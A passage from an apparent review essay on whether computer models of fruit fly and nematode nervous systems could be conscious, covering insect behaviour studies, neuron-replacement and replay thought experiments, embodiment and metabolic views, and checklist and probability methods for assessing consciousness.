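To be conscious on this theory, a system must solve the bee's problem in the right way. Just solving it is not enough, since a few lines of code could pick the poorer flower. Klein and Barron exclude room-cleaning robots, and they doubt that present reinforcement-learning programs qualify, because most of these pass signals in one direction and are less efficient than brains. They leave open whether any non-biological system could have an interface. They also concede that π is still unknown, so nobody can yet fully test a simulated fly for it.

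### What living insects do

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from bees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) gave bumblebees a choice between unheated feeders and feeders at 55 °C, a noxious temperature. The hot feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the unheated ones held between 10 and 40 per cent. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet, but fed at them more as the unheated solution got weaker. They chose by the feeders' colours, so the trade-off involved memory and the brain, not just a dulled reflex in the feet.

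Object play is harder to explain as meeting a need. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk straight to their food or turn aside to small wooden balls. The bees rolled the balls without any reward, between once and 117 times each. Bees also came to prefer the colour of a chamber where they had found balls.

Perry and Barron (2013) trained honeybees to tell visual patterns apart, rewarding correct choices and giving bitter quinine for wrong ones. The bees could also leave without choosing. They did so more often when the task was hard, which improved their overall results. In vertebrates, researchers have taken such behaviour as a sign that the animal monitors its own certainty. But Klein and Barron point out in their reply to the commentaries that a bee might leave simply because both options attract it equally, which would require no representation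 of its own uncertainty.

A honeybee has about a million neurons, six or seven times as many as a fruit fly, so results from bees do not automatically hold for flies, but some have parallels. Kaun and colleagues (2011) found that fruit flies will cross an electrified surface to reach a smell they have learned to associate with alcohol. This resembles the bumblebees' trade-off, although a strong learned attraction might overpower the avoidance. Flies deprived of mating also seek out alcohol, even though drinking it shortens their lives, according to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025). When Triphan and colleagues (2025) gave flies a small spinning carousel, some avoided it, while others kept coming back to ride. It is much less clear whether flies monitor their own certainty.

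The evidence that best fits phenomenal interface theory comes from studies of hunger. Food smells attract only hungry flies, and a well-fed fly does not learn about food at all. Researchers have traced part of this to circuits around the mushroom bodies. So in a living fly, the value of a smell depends on the state of the body as well as on the smell.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on emotion, prediction, attention, sleep and the distinction between self and other, and finds the evidence encouraging but short of formal certainty. Overgaard argues in *Insect Consciousness* (2021) that no available empirical method can show whether insects are conscious. Klein and Barron agree that behaviour alone will never distinguish animals that have experiences from those that don't. They call for studies of how the brain produces the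 behaviour, which would also provide the information that matters for judging whether a copy of the animal is conscious.

Klein and Barron find it obvious that insects feel pain in a basic sense, as a sensation that protects the body, much as hunger does, but many researchers disagree. The bumblebee experiment makes it less likely that insects respond to injury purely by reflex, but it does not show that the bees felt pain from the heat.

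### The worm

The case for *C. elegans* is weaker, and Barron and Klein themselves reject it. In 2016 they argued that the worm responds only to signals from its immediate surroundings and from inside its body. A hungry worm moves more, but at random, and has no spatial memory for planning a route. In 2025 they added that its drives mostly work in parallel and inhibit one another. This arrangement amounts to adding up weighted scores, as in the bee example, and requires no common framework.

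Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023), in *The Conscious Nematode*, make the most detailed attempt to reopen the question of whether nematodes are conscious. They take most of their hallmarks of consciousness from the theory of unlimited associative learning, which holds that an animal is probably conscious if it can learn about combinations of stimuli as wholes, build new associations on old ones, and connect events separated in time. The table gives Becerra and colleagues' verdicts on six hallmarks.

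| Hallmark | Found in *C. elegans*? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct global states | Yes | About 75% of the neurons active in waking fall silent in sleep; some anaesthetics change behaviour |
| Binding and integration | Yes | The worm combines chemical, mechanical and thermal signals; a model of its network has positive integrated information |
| Flexible values | Perhaps | Worms attracted to salt avoid it after 15 minutes with salt and no food |
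| Embodiment and self | Perhaps | A copy of the motor command helps correct sensory signals for the worm's own movement |
| Intentionality (states about things in the world) | Not known | Any map of the body or surroundings seems limited |
| Selective attention | Not known | None |

Two firm passes out of six is a modest score, and both need some caution. Sleep shows that the whole nervous system can change state, but not that either state feels like anything. The figure for integrated information comes from a simulation in which researchers reduced 277 neurons to six nodes and gave each node the same equations. Using that figure to show that the living worm is conscious, and then arguing that a simulated worm inherits consciousness from the living one, would be circular. The evidence that worms combine signals from several senses avoids this circularity.

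The change in the response to salt is also brief, with avoidance lasting less than five minutes, and nobody has yet shown that worms can learn lasting reversals of value. Attempts to teach worms to connect two events separated by a gap in time have also failed. As for pain, Elwood (2016) notes that nematodes detect harmful stimuli and move away, but an animal can do this by reflex, without feeling anything.

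Becerra and colleagues have several good replies. Unlimited associative learning is only a positive marker, so failing to show it does not prove that an animal lacks experience. The fruit fly larva searches for food much as the worm does, in a biased random walk of runs and turns. If random search rules out consciousness, the larva is not conscious, even if the adult fly is. The claim that worms search at random is also too simple. *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli* (2013) found that some worms taken off their food keep moving in one direction for tens of minutes, though this is not navigation by a remembered map.

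Their most far-reaching reply is that critics confuse having an experience with being able to use it. A worm might have some raw sensation that carries no information about its body or surroundings, a state other writers have compared to white noise. This possibility is hard to rule out and equally hard to test. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* (2026) observes that explanations of the worm's senses, movement and simple learning never need a separate feeling of saltiness or heat. It adds, correctly, that this does not show the worm has no experience.

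The worm also complicates the case for consciousness in insects. It will cross a toxic copper barrier to reach an attractive smell, and hunger affects whether it does. *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* examined how signals from the gut contribute to such changes. The worm's behaviour appears to be the same trade-off that people cite as evidence of consciousness in bees. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2020) assumes that worms are not conscious and concludes that such trade-offs are not valid evidence. Birch and colleagues instead suspect that in the worm one reflex merely inhibits another. If they are right, the trade-off in bees is still some evidence of consciousness, but only because of how bees' brains produce it.

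### What can pass to a model

Barron and Klein's argument is about what the central complex and its partners do, so it applies to a model only if the simulated structures do the same job. A wiring map can show that the structures are present, as *Does a label survive the loop?* (Kopel, 2026) did for the heading system, but a builder would also have to show how they function. For example, the simulated central complex would have to keep its heading when a landmark disappears and cancel the visual effects of the fly's own turns. The cancellation can't be tested in a model whose early visual neurons have gone silent, because there are no visual effects to cancel.

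The modelled mushroom body fails the same test. Shiu's model has no hunger that could change the value of a smell. In Minnick and colleagues' network, a constant did about as well as the mushroom body until they added a learning rule.

Behaviour that suggests an animal is conscious suggests the same of a model only if the model's behaviour has the same kind of cause. The bumblebee experiment is some evidence of consciousness because the bees used what they had learned to weigh sugar against heat. A programmer could make a simulated bee visit hot feeders with a single rule about sugar concentration, but its visits would then be evidence only of that rule. When Eon's simulated fly cleans its antennae, the simulated wiring triggers the grooming and trained controllers produce the movement. Only the triggering has a cause like the living fly's, and grooming is a reflex that few people would take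 as a sign of experience even in a living fly.

A model also cannot inherit a stronger case for consciousness than the original animal has. The worm firmly shows only two of the six hallmarks, so even a flawless version of BAAIWorm would inherit only those two.

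## Whether a computer simulation or a simulated body could be enough

If living flies are conscious, a computer program might one day simulate everything in a fly's nervous system that makes them so. Computational functionalists think the program would be conscious too, as long as it performed the right computations. Their critics expect it would only be a very detailed description of a conscious fly and would experience nothing. A better wiring map would not settle the disagreement. Philosophers have mostly argued about it through thought experiments on human brains, because people can say what they experience.

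### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for the functionalist side comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same qualia, or felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A description of that organisation lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. It does not include what the parts are made of.

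Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain would have the same organisation but no experience. Engineers could then, in principle, build a series of brains leading from his to the copy:

1. They replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and gives the same outputs.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron as well, and link the two chips directly, without turning the signals back into chemistry in between.
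3. They carry on with larger and larger groups until no neurons are left.

Behaviour stays the same throughout the series because the organisation never changes. The series runs from a man at a basketball game, who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache, to a system that is assumed to experience nothing.

As chips replace neurons one by one, experience might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then eliminate a whole field of experience, and putting it back would restore that experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has such sudden breaks. Experience might instead fade gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, a person halfway through the replacement, who sees pale pink and feels a mild twinge but says that the uniforms in front of him are bright red and complains that his head hurts. Joe is rational and paying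 attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the chips preserve experience, and so that the full silicon copy is conscious.

In a second version, he imagines a backup silicon circuit for up to a tenth of the brain, with a switch between the circuit and the neurons it copies. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produce red ones, flipping the switch repeatedly would make a person's experience of an apple alternate between red and blue. She would notice nothing, because the rest of her brain would carry on exactly as before.

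John Searle, a philosopher who rejected functionalism, thought the patient might notice. He imagined her realising that she is going blind and wanting to cry out, but hearing her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that her horror would be a new mental state, and that nothing has changed in her brain's organisation that could correspond to it. This is a good answer to Searle, but not to someone who accepts that the patient would not notice, as Schwitzgebel (2010) does in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He argues that if the input to the front of the brain is exactly the same, it is not absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. People who distrust a silicon brain's reports of its experiences also have no obvious reason to trust those of a brain that is half silicon.

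The argument assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does for the cells around it. Chalmers accepts that if silicon cannot do this, his principle does not apply to silicon brains. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only neurons, glia and similar materials can realise the necessary organisation.

A simulation also differs from a brain made of chips, which has a separate working part for every neuron. A computer keeps the neurons' values in memory and updates them with shared processors. To connect the two cases, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and leave written records, until one of them does all the work. He thinks that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the experience survives too. Someone who rejects this step can accept that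 the chip brain is conscious and still deny that the simulation is. Integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that the simulation is not conscious, for reasons to do with the physical causes inside a computer.

The argument is also harder to apply to flies. Joe's case is strange because he misjudges his own experience, but nobody knows whether flies make any judgements about theirs. A half-silicon fly might lose its experience without being mistaken about anything. The argument therefore applies to flies only indirectly, because if organisation is what matters in people, it would be odd for the material to matter in insects.

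Existing fly models do not meet the conditions of Chalmers's argument. A chip running Shiu and colleagues' equations could not replace a living fly neuron, because it would ignore gap junctions and neuropeptides, and the neighbouring cells would soon behave differently. Even a whole-brain emulation mirrors the brain only "to a selected level of detail" (Bradley and Saad, 2025, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*), and the argument applies to it only if that level is fine enough to determine everything the animal is disposed to do.

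### Simulated digestion and real arithmetic

Searle objected that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) quotes this remark in a discussion of brain simulation. Harnad makes the same point with a simulated waterfall, which is not wet. The argument is that a simulation usually lacks the effects of the physical process it simulates, so a simulated brain should lack consciousness, which is an effect of what brains do.

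But simulating some processes actually carries them out. If a program simulates a pocket calculator and someone enters 17 + 25, the answer 42 is a real sum. Unlike digestion, which has to break down actual food, addition only requires the right relation between inputs and outputs. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make the related point that a person needs living neurons to add two numbers, but a calculator doesn't.

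Functionalists think consciousness is like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs. Searle thought it was like digestion, and a computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza. The pizza example illustrates his view but gives someone who doubts it no reason to change their mind. The calculator example doesn't support functionalism either, because it shows only that some simulations of a thing are real instances of it.

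### What a simulation would have to realise

Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma have tried to state exactly what a simulation needs to share with a brain. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish four relations that a machine can have to a brain:

- It *simulates* the brain if people interpret its states as standing for the brain's states.
- It *implements* a computation if its physical states change in step with that computation for every relevant input, and not just in one recorded run.
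- It *intrinsically realises* the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions within the machine that affect what it does next, instead of groupings that an observer has chosen.
- It *duplicates* the brain if it also has the same physical make-up.

On their view, if consciousness is computational at all, it depends on intrinsic realisation. Simulating is too little, and duplicating is more than necessary.

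They illustrate the idea with a system of two on-off variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ and *y*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ⊕ *u*ₜ,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is *x*. Suppose both variables start at 0 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 from then on. The pair (*x*, *y*) runs through (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), so the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

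Four devices can produce this sequence. The first has two memory cells that update each other in a loop. The second is a chain with separate components for each time step, so no signal returns to an earlier part. The third is a lookup table that stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs, which for ten steps means 1,024 histories. The fourth is a trace player that displays the recorded sequence.

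The devices respond differently when someone interferes with them. Setting *y* to 0 after the first step makes the loop output only zeros from then on. The trace player continues with 1, 0, 1 regardless, and the table has no *y* to set. Holding *y* at 0 requires altering a separate component at every step in the chain, but only one component in the loop. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the loop has the target's internal organisation, but they do not suggest that the loop is conscious.

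A simulated brain would have to pass the same kind of test on a much larger scale. Its states, inputs, and the ways of disturbing and measuring it would all have to correspond to the original's, and every disturbance would have to have the corresponding effect. If the theory of consciousness in question depends on the body or the surroundings, those have to match too. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this organisation, a simulation that realises it is conscious whenever the original is. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions.

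Their result is still useful against the claim that a program is "only a simulation". That phrase describes how people use the program. Whether the machine running it realises an organisation depends on the machine, which can do so even while people use it for simulation. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious therefore has to name something the machine lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. For example, a connectome file has no activity, and a film of a brain does not respond when someone disturbs it.

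Shiu's fly model comes closer to realising a brain's organisation than a file or a film does, because the computer stores a voltage for each neuron, and changing one stored value can change that neuron's later spikes and those of its targets. But at most the computer realises the organisation of Shiu's equations, which is far simpler than that of a fly's brain. Kanai and Ma also leave open whether an ordinary digital computer can intrinsically realise such an organisation.

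The largest gap in their account is that they do not say which scale matters for consciousness. One can divide a brain into molecules, cells or regions, and several of these divisions may meet their conditions at once. They also do not offer a way to extract the relevant organisation from a real nervous system, and their mathematics covers only systems with finitely many states that change in discrete, fully determined steps. Because of these gaps, nobody can yet apply the test even to a model of a fly.

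### Living tissue and the mapmaker

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on features of living things and not on computation alone. Searle gave this name to his own position, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a recent version, in which experience may depend on the processes that keep an organism alive. Kanai and Ma reply that if metabolism is essential, it is part of the organisation a simulation must reproduce, and a program that omits it would not be enough for consciousness. They ask those who share Seth's view to explain what metabolism contributes.

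Klatzmann and Doerig turn that request into a test. Some biological naturalists might hold that chips could do all the brain's information processing, but that only living tissue would be conscious. In the thought experiment, a chip replaces a brain region that is crucial for consciousness, and the patient behaves exactly as before and insists that she is conscious. No experiment could show that her experience had gone, because experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what people report or do. Klatzmann and Doerig mention a blind patient in whom electrodes in the visual cortex produced simple visual experiences. Researchers know this only because the patient said so, and on this version of biological naturalism such reports would always be open to doubt.

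Biological naturalists can avoid the problem by claiming that living tissue processes information in ways that chips cannot. They would then have to show that chips cannot carry out the process, and that consciousness changes when the process changes. For instance, voltages in neurons vary continuously, and a digital computer has to round them. If brain activity is chaotic, tiny rounding errors will grow until the simulation follows a different path from the brain. Weather models diverge from the real weather in the same way, but they still capture how hurricanes form and their size and speed. A biological naturalist would need evidence that consciousness depends on the brain's exact path and not on its general pattern. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

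Their test is also a problem for functionalists, because if the patient's reports cannot show that she lost her experience, they cannot show that she kept it either. Chalmers says there would be no point in running his switch experiment, since everybody knows that the subject would report no change. He thinks this result would still be evidence for his view, but a biological naturalist would have predicted the same report. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that a view no experiment can support might still be true, and that computational functionalism and biological naturalism might both be false.

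A more sweeping attack on functionalism appeared in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claims to show that no program could ever be conscious, whatever theory of consciousness turns out to be right. He works at Google DeepMind but states that the paper does not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument runs:

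1. A machine by itself contains only continuously varying physical states, such as voltages.
2. These become a computation only when someone groups them into symbols, for example by treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same "1".
3. Only a being that already has experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, can do this.
4. Computation therefore presupposes experience, and cannot be what produces it.

He supports the second step with the example of a device that passes through a fixed series of voltages. People using different decoding rules could read the series as a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices.

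A functionalist can answer most of this with Kanai and Ma's distinctions. Reading the voltages as music or as prices changes their labels, but not the order in which states follow each other or what would happen if somebody disturbed the device. If experience depends on that pattern of causes, the label is irrelevant and no mapmaker is required. Lerchner also points out that the same voltages could be divided more finely or more coarsely. This is harder to answer because Kanai and Ma leave the question of scale unsolved. It is a weak point in functionalism, but Lerchner has not shown that the question has no solution.

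Lerchner's argument about causes is less convincing. He writes that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner holds that an animal's experience is itself a physical state and so can have physical effects, but a functionalist can say the same about a running computer.

Lerchner replies to the gradual replacement argument that a chip copying only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out its metabolism and its chemical exchanges with the body, just as a mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a living heart does. This is a fair criticism of a crude chip, but Chalmers's chips also handle chemical signals. The reply also leaves the puzzle about Joe unsolved, because on Lerchner's view people who received the chips would lose their experience but go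 on sincerely describing it.

He allows that a non-living, artificial system might have the right physical make-up for consciousness, but it would then be conscious because of that make-up and never because of its program.

### Playing a brain back to itself

Gidon and colleagues devised a thought experiment that separates the activity of a brain from the causes of that activity. A woman looks at a green light and presses a button to report that she sees it, while researchers record every spike of every neuron in her brain. They then manipulate her brain in three steps.

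In the first step, electrodes force each neuron to repeat its recorded spikes at the recorded times. The electrodes override all other influences, so the neurons no longer make one another fire. The woman presses the button again because the replay also drives the neurons that control her hand. In the second step, the researchers use light to block every synapse in the brain. The firing does not change, because the synapses no longer contributed to it. In the third step, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive, and run the replay in both pieces. They could keep dividing the brain until its neurons were scattered, each still firing at its recorded times.

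At which step, if any, does she stop seeing green? If it is the first, two brains with identical spikes differ in experience, even though the electrodes seem to do very little harm, since they only make each neuron do what it did before. If she still sees green after all three steps, a scattered set of disconnected cells can have an experience. Gidon and colleagues do not choose an answer, but they show what defenders of each theory would have to accept. IIT implies that she stops seeing green in the first step, because it ties consciousness to causes and effects among the neurons. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that she stops in the third, when surgery changes the shape of the field. Recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory and higher-order theories, as usually stated, do not rule out a conscious scattered brain. Their defenders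 could add a requirement that neurons influence one another, but they would need a reason other than avoiding this result.

The corresponding experiment is easy with a computer model, because a program can record every spike in a simulated fly and play the recording back later. The table shows what each answer implies about the original run and the playback.

| When does the woman's experience stop? | What experience depends on | A running simulation | Playback of saved spikes |
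|---|---|---|---|
| When the replay starts | Neurons causing one another to fire | Could qualify, if links between stored values count as causes | Not conscious |
| When light blocks the synapses | Biochemical events at synapses | Fails, unless the role of these events matters and not their chemistry | Not conscious |
| When surgeons remove tissue | The brain's physical layout or its field | Fails on an ordinary computer | Not conscious |
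| Never | The pattern of spikes | Could qualify, if the material does not matter | Could qualify on the same condition |

If the pattern of spikes is enough for experience and the material is irrelevant, then a machine that reads out a list could have an experience without computing anything, which is awkward for functionalists. Kanai and Ma avoid this by treating the playback as a trace player. If one neuron is disturbed during the replay, the others continue unchanged, so the replay lacks the relevant organisation.

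Their answer faces a puzzle that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. Nobody disturbs a neuron during the replay, so it is hard to see why the effects of a disturbance that never happens should matter to what the woman feels now. Kanai and Ma reply that these unrealised effects depend on parts that are active at the time. In their two-variable loop, the memory cell whose disturbance would change the future also produces each present state. In the replayed brain, the electrodes produce each state, and the links between neurons play no part. This gives a principled reason to put the loss in the first step, but only for people who already think that causal organisation matters.

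Searle's comparison with digestion suggests the opposite answer. As Gidon and colleagues observe, replaying the muscle contractions and enzyme secretions of a real stomach would digest real food, and replaying the activity of heart muscle would pump blood. If the brain produces consciousness in the way the stomach digests food, a replay in living neurons ought to produce it too. The answer would matter for animal research, because a whole-brain replay of severe pain in a laboratory animal would be either a serious harm or no worse than an experiment under deep anaesthesia.

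### Virtual bodies and Lego robots

Many people who doubt that a brain simulated on a computer could be conscious think it might be if it had a body. This view rests on two separate ideas, which lead to different requirements for consciousness.

Sensorimotor theories, such as that of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, explain perception as a practical grasp of how sensations change when one moves. Seeing a tomato as round is, roughly, being prepared for how it will look from the side. On this view, perception requires a closed loop between movement and the senses. This requirement does not obviously exclude a virtual body, since a physics simulator can make sensory input depend lawfully on movement. Kanai and Ma can also accept the requirement, since they would count the body and its surroundings as part of what the simulation has to realise.

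On a sensorimotor theory, a loop between sensing and acting is not enough for perception, because otherwise a thermostat would perceive the temperature. The system must also use the way its input depends on its movements. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, smell guides the body, but a hand-written rule calculates the turns, so any practical grasp of the situation lies mostly in that rule. Vision contributes almost nothing to the behaviour of Eon's fly, so it would be hard to say on a sensorimotor theory that this fly sees.

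Members of the OpenWorm project have run a model of the worm's network on a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of the nose and wheels in place of muscles. The robot meets the basic requirement because its wheels change what the sonar detects, but this loop differs from the worm's. A worm bends its way through soil and senses chemicals, and a network wired for that life does not evidently track how echoes change as wheels turn. If the robot perceived anything on this theory, it would do so only in a very limited way, and its likeness to a worm would not be evidence that it did.

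Lerchner denies that any such loop could help. A robot's sensors turn heat into a voltage and then into a number, and its controller handles only numbers. He compares the robot to a weather model connected to live instruments, which receives data about the atmosphere without becoming an atmosphere. He grants that sensors can connect a system's symbols to things in the world. His objection depends on the mapmaker argument and on the assumption that any experience would have to arise in the controller, whereas a sensorimotor theorist looks for experience in the whole exchange between body and surroundings.

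Metabolic views require much more. They connect experience with autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and repairs its own parts, and with the constant effort to keep its body in a state it can survive. On these views, an animal feels because things can go well or badly for it and because it can die.

A virtual body does not meet this condition just by having an energy level. A programmer could give a simulated fly a number that falls as it walks and rises as it eats, and delete the fly when the number reaches zero. The number would affect behaviour, but the computer would use electricity whether the fly ate or starved, and one line of code could restore the fly to full health. Eon's fly does not have even this kind of energy level. A functionalist could argue that only the regulating role of metabolism matters, and that a sufficiently detailed virtual metabolism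 could fill it. On this view, the fly would need a simulated body that broke down in the virtual world unless the fly's own activity maintained it. Someone who thinks that actual flows of energy and matter are essential would reject a virtual metabolism however detailed it was.

Losing power does not threaten the Lego robot's existence in the way that starvation threatens a worm's. When the battery is flat, the robot's owner can recharge it and restart the same program from a file. The robot may seem closer to an animal because it is a physical object with a battery that can run down, but the worm network does nothing to keep the battery charged, and the robot neither makes nor repairs its bricks.

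Klatzmann and Doerig make the same demand of defenders of metabolic views as of other biological naturalists. If self-maintenance gives an organism some capacity that matters for consciousness, defenders should say which one, so that researchers can look for its effects. If self-maintenance matters regardless of its effects, no experiment could tell a feeling organism from an unfeeling machine that behaves identically. Naming the capacity is also risky for defenders, because engineers might then find a way to build it into something that cannot die.

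## Checking a model against theories, and the problem of very small networks

Even if the right computation would be enough for consciousness, we would still need to know which computation that is. Neuroscientists have proposed many theories but agree on none of them. One way to make progress is to work out what each of several theories requires of a system and check how many of those requirements a model meets.

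### A checklist drawn from rival theories

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) develop this method for AI systems in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis for the practical reason that, if consciousness depends on computation, studying how a system works can help settle whether it is likely to be conscious. They turn each of the leading theories into "indicator properties", which are features a researcher could look for in a machine.

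Their list has fourteen indicators. Two come from recurrent processing theory, four from global workspace theory and four from higher-order theories. One comes from attention schema theory, which links consciousness to a brain's model of its own attention, and one from predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects the errors. The last two concern agency and embodiment. The list leaves out integrated information theory (IIT) because IIT conflicts with computational functionalism.

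Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory, and some groups of them are said to be sufficient together. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious. How much more likely depends on how closely its functions resemble those in the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how confident one is in computational functionalism. They prefer this method to judging by behaviour, because engineers can train a machine that works very differently from people to imitate them. In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing AI systems. The 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, keeps the approach and allows for indicators from future theories.

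The table applies four of the indicators to Eon's virtual fly. Two concern the brain, and two concern its connection to a body.

| Indicator | Does Eon's fly have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence in the modules that process input | Probably | The copied wiring contains feedback loops, and simulated spikes travel round them |
| Global broadcast of information to all modules | Not shown | Activity can spread widely, but nobody has identified a workspace in the model |
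| Agency: learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals | No | The synapses never change, and the fly has no hunger or other need to weigh against another |
| Embodiment: modelling how outputs change inputs, and using that model | Not shown | Movement changes taste and touch, but a closed loop is not yet a model of the loop |

Recurrence is the one criterion the model probably meets, and it is easy to meet. In the BANC map, 144,122 of the 146,769 neurons that Kopel analysed belong to a single set in which a signal can travel from any neuron to any other and back. Almost any program that copies such a map will therefore contain recurrence, and scrambling the connections would still leave plenty of loops. Minnick and colleagues' fly does better on agency once it has a learning rule, though it barely associates the odour with the punishment.

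These verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the indicators. A lenient judge could say that Eon's fly pursues competing goals, because it interrupts its walk towards food to clean its antennae. A strict one would point out that the firing of a few chosen neurons triggers each routine. Butlin and colleagues ask for similarity to the functions described in the theories, which leaves the judge to decide how much is enough.

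### Sorting the theories by level

The checklist is of little use to people who reject computational functionalism. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, tried in September to include them as well. Their group spans Google DeepMind and several universities, and Anil Seth, who defends a biological view, is a member. They sort theories by how finely one has to describe a system to settle what it experiences. Their hierarchy has five levels of description:

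1. behaviour
2. the computations behind the behaviour
3. the causal structure within the system
4. the organisation of the whole organism
5. the organism together with its environment

Each description in the list is finer than the one before. Systems with the same causal structure also perform the same computations and behave alike, but systems that behave alike may compute differently. Consciousness depends on the level of computation according to global workspace theory, on causal structure according to IIT, and on the organism according to metabolic views. A theory that requires a particular material, such as living tissue, also restricts what can realise the levels.

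Chandaria and colleagues then calculate a probability. An assessor divides her confidence among the levels, estimates the chance that the system has what consciousness would need at each level, and averages those chances, weighted by her confidence in each level. The example below applies this step to Eon's fly, using invented figures.

| Level | Confidence that this level is decisive | Chance that the fly has what is needed | Product |
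|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Computation | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Causal structure | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Organism | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Organism and environment | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The total is about 0.054. More than half of it comes from behaviour, although the assessor gives that level only a tenth of her confidence. If she moves that tenth to the organism, the total falls to about 0.024, even though she has learned nothing new about the fly. The full model also links the levels and gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence.

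In trial assessments by Chandaria and colleagues, the results for a human and a thermostat were what most people would expect. For current language models, the results ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the assessor read the evidence and divided her confidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating this as a measured range. Two people can use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the fly or about which level matters, and the 2023 checklist is less useful for this. They still have to decide how to divide their confidence before they use it.

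### Consciousness in nine neurons or fewer

An older argument, which also mentions a thermostat, challenges the theories behind both methods. In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner consider theories that name some mechanism as the source of consciousness. They argue that each mechanism could be built from a handful of neurons that hardly anyone would call conscious. If such a small network isn't conscious, the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is incomplete.

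Two neurons that send signals to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, that system is conscious. Three interconnected neurons are enough for synchronised firing.

Other theories associate consciousness with winner-take-all resonance. Several neurons compete to represent the input, the strongest suppresses the others, and the winner and the input neurons that support it then keep each other active. A minimal version needs three competing neurons, each connected to all three input neurons. It may also need a neuron to control "vigilance", which sets how closely the winner must match the input. With these seven neurons, the network can settle into resonant states, learn, and hold information in working memory.

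Herzog and colleagues aim their most elaborate construction at a 1998 proposal by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman. Tononi and Edelman looked for a functional cluster, a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else, and that has a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues take nine neurons in three clusters of three. By weakening the connections between clusters, they can make each cluster stand out as sharply as they like.

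To supply the rich repertoire, they give each neuron 2ᵖ possible states, described by *p* bits. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote within 100 milliseconds, on the second within the next 50, and on bit number *k* within 200/2ᵏ milliseconds. The total time is

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds,

which stays below 200 however large *p* is. With *p* = 10, each neuron has 1,024 states and the cluster agrees on one of them in 199.8 milliseconds. Any one neuron then shares all ten bits with the other two, which gives the cluster a high score for complexity.

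Real neurons are too slow for this. The tenth vote would have to finish in 0.2 milliseconds, but a spike in Shiu's fly model takes 1.8 milliseconds just to arrive. With that delay, neurons could complete only the first six votes in time, which gives six bits, or 64 states. The construction still works against a purely mathematical criterion, because such a criterion sets no limit on how fast neurons can be.

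For theories that rely on a loop between action and perception, Herzog and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose network has two neurons and no internal feedback. A sensory neuron registers the temperature and drives an output neuron that switches the heater. The heater changes the temperature of the room, which the sensory neuron then registers, closing the loop.

Herzog and colleagues think recurrence and complexity are both probably necessary for consciousness. Conscious perception seems to take several hundred milliseconds, for example, and a single neuron's membrane cannot hold a signal that long, so the brain needs loops to sustain it. But they argue that such necessary conditions are not sufficient, even together. Their claim that the small networks are unconscious is the weaker part of the argument, because nobody has tested it or knows how to.

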